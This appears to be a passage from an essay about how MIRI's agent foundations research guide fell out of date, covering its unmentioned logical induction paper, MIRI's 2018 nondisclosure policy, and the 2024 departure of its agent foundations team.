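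The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. The researcher agreed that the route could be better and was already trying to train people, but thought that copying the courses and degrees of settled fields would fail, because the task was to teach people to build their own way of seeing the problem, and nobody had done that on a large scale. The post's writer pointed to philosophy, whose teachers face the same difficulty and give students many incompatible views to read, hoping that one will prompt an idea even if all of them are wrong. By contrast, nearly all the books on MIRI's reading list are reliable accounts of settled mathematics, and a student could read every one without finding any disagreement about what an agent is.

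The filtering argument is stronger if only a handful of people will ever matter, because losing the rest would then do little harm. MIRI's field guide compares the problem to an iron cube too heavy for the few people who could get their hands on it, so the staff who wrote it evidently thought more people were needed.

Some advice for newcomers is openly discouraging. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* is meant for people who want to work out how to design an AI that does what humans want. Its author calls this "very hard" and doesn't especially recommend trying. The author thinks stopping research that makes AI more capable is more important, and that raising human intelligence is a better investment.

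## Whether a reading list can keep up with an unfinished field

Newcomers needed to know which problems were still open. When MIRI released Soares's research guide in November 2014, it promised to update the guide regularly "as new lines of research open up". It did so for a few months, and in March 2015 it announced "significant updates" to the guide along with a new annotated bibliography (MIRI 2015). After that, MIRI mostly left the list of papers unchanged and added notices to the page.

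### Notices instead of updates

The guide began as an introduction to all of MIRI's research, but by September 2016 it covered only part. Soares noted that month that the guide was based on the agent foundations agenda and that MIRI now had a second agenda, on machine learning. Readers who wanted to know about the newer directions had to read that second agenda.

In March 2019 the staff admitted that they had updated the guide only lightly since 2015, mostly by changing its textbooks. They now told programmers that they could apply directly for a workshop or an engineering job at MIRI without knowing anything about its research. They advised people who wanted to understand the problems to start with Embedded Agency and the field guide, then use the links in Soares's guide for further reading on particular topics.

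In June 2022 the staff recommended the field guide, Wentworth's post on independent research, and a page of conversations from late 2021 between MIRI's researchers and other people in the field. They told anyone with more questions to post on LessWrong or contact Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a separate AI safety organisation. None of the three introduces the problems of agent foundations, and a reader has to go on to the 2019 notice below to find Embedded Agency.

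### The missing paper on logical uncertainty

Soares's section on logical uncertainty shows how old the guide is. He writes that a formal theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty "does not yet exist" and recommends five papers, none later than 2015. Soares and four other researchers released *Logical Induction* in September 2016, the same month as the note about the second agenda, but nobody added it to the section.

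In that paper, Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner who gives the statement a probability of 30% must buy or sell shares at 30 cents. Traders are programs that place orders based on each day's prices. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

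This condition rules out many kinds of bad reasoning. Suppose the reasoner prices "this program prints 0" at 50 cents and "this program does not print 0" at 30 cents. A trader can buy both shares for 80 cents and be sure of getting $1 back, without knowing anything about the program. If the reasoner made such mistakes forever, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor must eventually stop making them. For a similar reason, the price of a statement can't swing between 40 and 60 cents forever, because a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the reasoner learns to assign about a 10% probability to the claim that a particular distant digit is a 7.

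Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet the condition, even when it has to price statements about its own prices. One such statement is "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false and traders want to sell. If the price is lower, the sentence is true and they want to buy. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change smoothly as prices change, which guarantees that stable prices exist. A student who has worked through Garrabrant's topological exercises has already met the kind of theorem used in this proof.

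They call their result a partial solution and the algorithm "ultimately impractical", and they leave four problems open:

- The algorithm is extremely slow.
- Nobody can direct it to think about one particular question, such as an unproved conjecture.
- It has no guarantee of giving sensible answers about what would follow if something false were true, which is what decision theory needs in order to compare actions that a fixed program won't take.
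- It finds new theories only by trying every possible pattern, so it doesn't explain how Einstein could come up with a theory that accounted for an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for a long time.

One could defend Soares's sentence on the grounds that, given these gaps, no complete theory exists, but he has described the situation differently. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) wrote that a few years earlier MIRI couldn't write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, and "today we can write down logical induction". A newcomer who used only the guide would have started from the earlier position and might have spent months looking for something its author already had. Readers who followed the 2019 notice were better off, because Demski and Garrabrant explain logical induction in Embedded Agency.

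### Why the guide fell behind

Lack of time is part of the explanation. By late 2018 Soares was MIRI's executive director, and he wrote that he wasn't putting a lot of time into writing papers. But adding a sixth title to a list takes minutes, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, July 2017) gave a shorter account of the same result without the proofs. The textbooks on the page changed, so people at MIRI were still editing it. Probably no researcher was responsible for checking whether the papers were still the right ones.

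MIRI's needs had changed too. The periods below come from MIRI's strategy update of 2024.

| Period | MIRI's main work | Advice added to the guide |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | Agent foundations, and helping the new alignment field get started | Textbooks and papers for future mathematical researchers |
| 2017–2020 | New research that relied heavily on engineering | Programmers should apply directly, and others should start with Embedded Agency |
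| 2021–2022 | Looking for a better plan, with smaller-scale support for the older research | Read the field guide and Wentworth, and ask Redwood or LessWrong |
| From 2023 | Policy and public communication | None |

In 2018 Soares wrote that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with an unusual kind of mathematician, but could now make good use of engineers from many backgrounds. The new work involved building software to test ideas, much of it in Haskell, a functional programming language. Helm had recommended learning functional programming, but Soares had cut that recommendation from the guide. A guide for mathematicians was of little use in recruiting these engineers.

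In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the engineering project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. Staff had told programmers 21 months earlier that they could skip the reading. MIRI's agent foundations research continued throughout, but MIRI made no effort to expand the team in 2021 and 2022, so even a student who had finished everything in the guide would have found few places to apply for.

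### Research that newcomers could not see

On 22 November 2018, a week after Demski and Garrabrant posted their complete text, Soares announced that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside MIRI unless the staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

Soares gave several reasons. MIRI was in a hurry, and its researchers would progress faster if they didn't have to explain themselves to a wide audience. Insights about safe AI might also help people build more powerful AI, and nobody could tell in advance which ones would. Researchers who worried about this had been avoiding whole areas of thought, and they reported thinking more freely when they knew a discussion would stay private. Soares also said that MIRI was encouraging its researchers to make "exposition and distillation a secondary priority",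 even in their public work. He conceded in a footnote that senior staff had never been particularly good at explaining their work, but they had previously made it a priority to try.

The first drawback Soares listed was that MIRI would have a harder time attracting and evaluating new researchers. Solving a current problem and sending in the result had been one of the two main routes into MIRI, and people can't do that if they can't see the problems. Soares said that MIRI would work hard to offset some of this loss. In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, called the policy useful, if only because others could learn from its consequences.

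Soares defended the policy with an example from physics. Michael Faraday discovered a great deal about electromagnetism, but could pass on his understanding only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed it in three lines. Soares thought that MIRI's current work was at best like Faraday's notes, and that most practical scientists could wait for the equations. That is reasonable advice for most scientists, but Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday, as Soares says himself. A newcomer who hopes to contribute to an unfinished field likewise needs to read its unfinished work.

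The policy can't explain most of the guide's decline, though. The staff had largely stopped updating the list of papers three years earlier, and the paper on logical induction was public from the start. The guide also omits Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism, which MIRI named as its most interesting published research of 2020. When a reader asked whether the guide was enough for newer directions like these, Garrabrant replied that nobody had really updated the list since before he joined MIRI in 2015.

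### The end of the team

In April 2024 MIRI revived its newsletter, which had stopped in July 2022, a month after the last notice on the guide. In the *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the staff explained that they had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and more hopeful about agreements between governments to halt the most advanced AI development. Public communication and policy were now MIRI's top priority.

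Two months later, MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had come to doubt that its work would produce significant results before advanced AI arrived. The leadership had considered changing the team's focus or letting it become an independent group with its own funding under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both.

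Demski (2024) wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He had been out of work for a little over a month and hadn't yet found funding. The discussions that led to the decision had also taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

MIRI's pessimism is a judgement about how much time is left, and some people who care about the problem disagree. One commenter on the 2024 strategy update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, many starting from similar assumptions. The commenter considered the failure of so few people weak evidence that the problem was hopeless, and wanted more people to develop their own approaches. If the commenter is right, newcomers lost their best-known guides when the field needed people with different ideas.

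### What lasted and what did not

One way for a reading list to keep up is to include only mathematics that will last. Garrabrant's defence of the reading list comes close to this, since his reasons for learning mathematics would hold whatever MIRI did next. The textbooks have aged well. The staff replaced only one of the four basic books from 2014, and they chose an older book to replace it. The proof of Löb's theorem and the answers to the fixed-point exercises won't change.

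Even if a reading list is limited to mathematics, someone has to choose which mathematics, and a student who spends two years on the logic in Soares's guide may be badly prepared for Kosoy's research. The student also still has to find out which problems are open.

Only the guide's contact details went out of date faster than its information about open problems. It lacks the paper on logical uncertainty and still has Soares's remark that corrigibility is "basically brand-new". In the section on Vingean reflection, he still sends readers to partial solutions to the problem of agents that build successors like themselves. In 2018, however, he wrote that he had found a solution to the original version and that a paper would be out soon or, "at least, eventually."

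The other answer is to rely on live contact with researchers and on overviews that carry a date. Contact is the best source of current information, but the routes to it were the least durable part of the guide:

- Soares told readers to solve problems from the researchers' forum. By March 2019 LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had replaced it.
- The staff invited engineers to apply in March 2019. By December 2020 Soares had given up on the project as MIRI's main effort.
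- The same notice advertised workshops on AI risk. By June 2022 MIRI wasn't running them.
- Garrabrant advised newcomers to talk to someone at MIRI. From July 2024 he and his team no longer worked there.

A new way of reaching people doesn't help newcomers who don't know the old one has closed. Overviews hold up better when they date their claims. If Soares had written "as of November 2014, no formal theory exists", that would still be accurate, and a reader in 2026 would know to check for something newer.

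Embedded Agency lies between a textbook and a list of open problems. Its central contrast between Alexei and Emmy doesn't depend on who is working on the problems or where to send results, although Demski still had to revise the text in 2020. Its further reading will go out of date, as the guide's did, but a newcomer can skip the references and still learn what the problems are.

### Entry material in 2025 and 2026

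In January 2026, the newest notice on MIRI's guide was still the one from June 2022. Smaller groups and individuals, including Kosoy, Gergely and Kōshin, the Moonshot programme and Iliad, had taken over the introductory material, and each taught their own version of the subject.

The 2019 notice is still better advice than the 2022 one for someone who wants to know what agent foundations is about, because it starts with Embedded Agency. Someone who already knows the mathematics can read Iliad's published notes, which are newer than anything in MIRI's guide.

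Iliad's staff also have a practical reason to keep their notes correct, because they scheduled another Intensive for September 2026, and people who reuse notes to teach find out which parts are wrong or confusing. MIRI had a similar reason to maintain its guide when it was recruiting mathematicians, and the largest updates date from that time.
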